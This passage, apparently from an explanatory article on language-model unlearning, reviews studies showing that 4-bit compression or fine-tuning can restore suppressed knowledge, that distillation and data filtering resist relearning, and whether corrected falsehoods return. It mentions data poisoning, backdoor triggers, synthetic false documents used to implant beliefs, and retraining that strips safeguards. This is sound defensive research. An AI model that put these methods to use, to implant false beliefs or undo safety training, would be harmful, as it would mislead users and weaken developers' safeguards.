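| Ascent, with training on retained text | 0.0 → 17.9 | 28.9 → 50.1 |
| Ascent, with predictions on retained text held steady | 13.0 → 75.6 | 27.1 → 50.9 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 0.4 → 66.0 | 46.1 → 51.4 |
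| NPO, with predictions on retained text held steady | 12.4 → 70.9 | 36.6 → 53.7 |

Compression hardly changed the retrained models' scores, so it does not generally improve a model's memory. The unlearned models' scores rose after compression because the text was still in their weights.

The 83% does not mean that the models came within 17% of their original state. For ascent with steady predictions, Zhang and colleagues say that the model retained 13% of its knowledge of the novels before compression and about 89% after it. The published scores match these percentages if 13.0 is divided by the original model's 99.8, and 75.6 by the compressed original's 85.3. Measured against the uncompressed original, the 89% would be 76%.

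In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how far unlearning moved the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It left 83% of them unchanged. The average change was about 0.00003, whereas the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values was 0.268. A change this small alters the rounded value only if the weight lies right beside a rounding boundary, and the chance of that is roughly the change divided by the gap, or about 1 in 9,000. When the weights were compressed to 4 bits, more than 99.9% of them were the same with and without unlearning.

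Larger changes to the model can prevent this, but they can also damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried bigger updates, limited to the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With one version of NPO, this cut the match with the novels after compression from 66.0 to zero. With one version of gradient ascent, however, it also cut the model's score on a trivia test from 6.7 to zero, even before compression. The results depended heavily on the chosen settings.

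Mishra and Mehreen instead require the model's scores on forgotten examples to move at least half a rounding gap from their original values. They argue that this forces the weights across rounding boundaries, which doesn't strictly follow because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a score. They do report that forgetting survived 4-bit compression. *KUDA* (2026), which describes another method, reports no consistent recovery of forgotten content at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit compression made the model somewhat less useful. Developers can also check for this failure by testing the compressed model that users will get.

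### What a fresh model doesn't inherit

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning would be secure if it made a model behave exactly like one never trained on the unwanted data. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. Two models can therefore behave almost identically even though one has much more stored in its weights.

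A third model started from random weights and learned only from the oracle's probabilities, a procedure called distillation. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Distillation trains a student model only to match its teacher's output, so it doesn't pass on knowledge in the teacher's weights that never affects that output. The bilingual model already had knowledge of Korean, and it could match the oracle's output just by not using it.

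Distillation also worked with realistic teachers. Lee and colleagues unlearned Korean in one model, and multiplication and division in another, then distilled each into a randomly initialized student. The students regained the lost ability much more slowly than their teachers did. The results also depended on the teacher's quality. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. After a method that makes predictions on unwanted material as uncertain as possible, the figures were 1.3% and 80%, and the student was harder to retrain.

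Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N .$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to give up. The method then repairs the damaged model, using the undamaged version as the teacher. Raising $\alpha$ makes the removal more robust but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation.

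That saves a modest amount of computation, but the method also needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This could matter more to a developer with poisoned data, who may be able to afford retraining but not know where all the bad documents are. However, the teacher must first stop expressing the falsehood in any context. If it no longer recommends baking cakes at 450°F but still assumes hotter ovens when it draws up a budget, the student will probably learn to do the same.

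These experiments used models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, and removed broad abilities rather than single facts. The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues removed dangerous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. A lighter version of the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods made a similar trade-off. They blame insufficient repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

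### Models that never saw the material

Filtering the training data avoids leaving hidden content in the model, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text about biology that could be misused. Their strictest filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A milder version used a small classifier to restore flagged documents that were harmless in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

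The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues say that training could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

A gentler test in the same study is more relevant to falsehoods. The researchers fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the removed subject. The filtered models' scores on that subject did not change. Other models had learned the material but had undergone circuit breaking, which turns hidden states for unwanted text away from their original direction. These models rapidly lost their protection. Suppression is a learned behaviour, so ordinary training can erode it even when nobody is trying to undo it.

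Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information in its prompt, such as a hoax in a search result. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no defence worked when they combined retraining with supplied text.

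As a further safeguard, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with false information, then mixed these versions into the last part of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on questions about the real subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from the documents to guess better, and that rewriting the documents one at a time did not produce a coherent false account. The second explanation fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that false documents must be consistent with one another to implant a belief.

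Developers can't simply copy this filter to deal with a falsehood, because it removed a whole subject. If some pages named the wrong town for a company, it would remove the accurate pages about the company too, and the model would have to guess. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. A false date is clearly the precise kind, but a favourable slant towards a government may be closer to a general tendency, so filtering might do less to prevent it.

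### When the stored content is false

Most of these tests concern true information that is private, copyrighted or dangerous, and assume that somebody wants to recover it. A model's weights don't mark which statements are true, so a falsehood could presumably also remain in them after the model stops repeating it. But few people have a reason to recover a falsehood from a repaired chatbot, and an attacker who could retrain the model could just as easily teach it the falsehood again. The greater risk is that the falsehood returns by accident, when a company compresses the model or a customer fine-tunes it for another purpose.

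There is very little direct evidence on whether unlearned content is gone or only suppressed. Mishra and Mehreen included a set of Twitter misinformation in their compression tests, and they report that with existing unlearning methods, nearly all the forgotten knowledge returns when the model is compressed to 4 bits. They measured whether the old content reappears, but not whether the model gives the true answer instead.

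*OFFSIDE* (2025) is a benchmark for unlearning misinformation in models that process both images and text. In one experiment, researchers applied unlearning to models and then fine-tuned them on a set of facts, a step they call corrective relearning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factual score on the material it was meant to forget (lower is better) was then 7.87–8.49 for four of the five unlearning methods and 4.55 for the fifth. Without unlearning, the fine-tuned model scored 8.36. Unlearning first therefore made little difference for most methods, although these scores don't show whether the material had returned or had never been removed.

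After Tian and Rizoiu used true statements to correct false capitals, the false capitals did not return in direct answers during later unrelated training, but they had been corrected rather than unlearned. No one seems to have published a test of whether a falsehood that a large language model picked up in pretraining returns after it has been unlearned and the model has gone through ordinary fine-tuning.

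Compression could undo a correction as well as an unlearning step, because rounding erases any sufficiently small change. Rounding to 4 bits might bring back a falsehood that a model learned in pretraining and a developer later corrected with small updates. It might also restore a truth that the model learned first and light fine-tuning later overrode with a falsehood. The experiments described here cover neither case, but both would be easy to test.

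A repair may not have to remove the poisoned content completely. Shankar and colleagues consider true forgetting the minimum useful defence against a backdoor, because the attacker knows the trigger and can keep using it. A plain falsehood has no such trigger, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require complete removal. For a falsehood, it should be enough that the model answers correctly in ordinary use and still does so after compression and fine-tuning. A developer could check this before release by compressing one copy of the repaired model, fine-tuning another on the sort of data customers use, and repeating the original tests on both.
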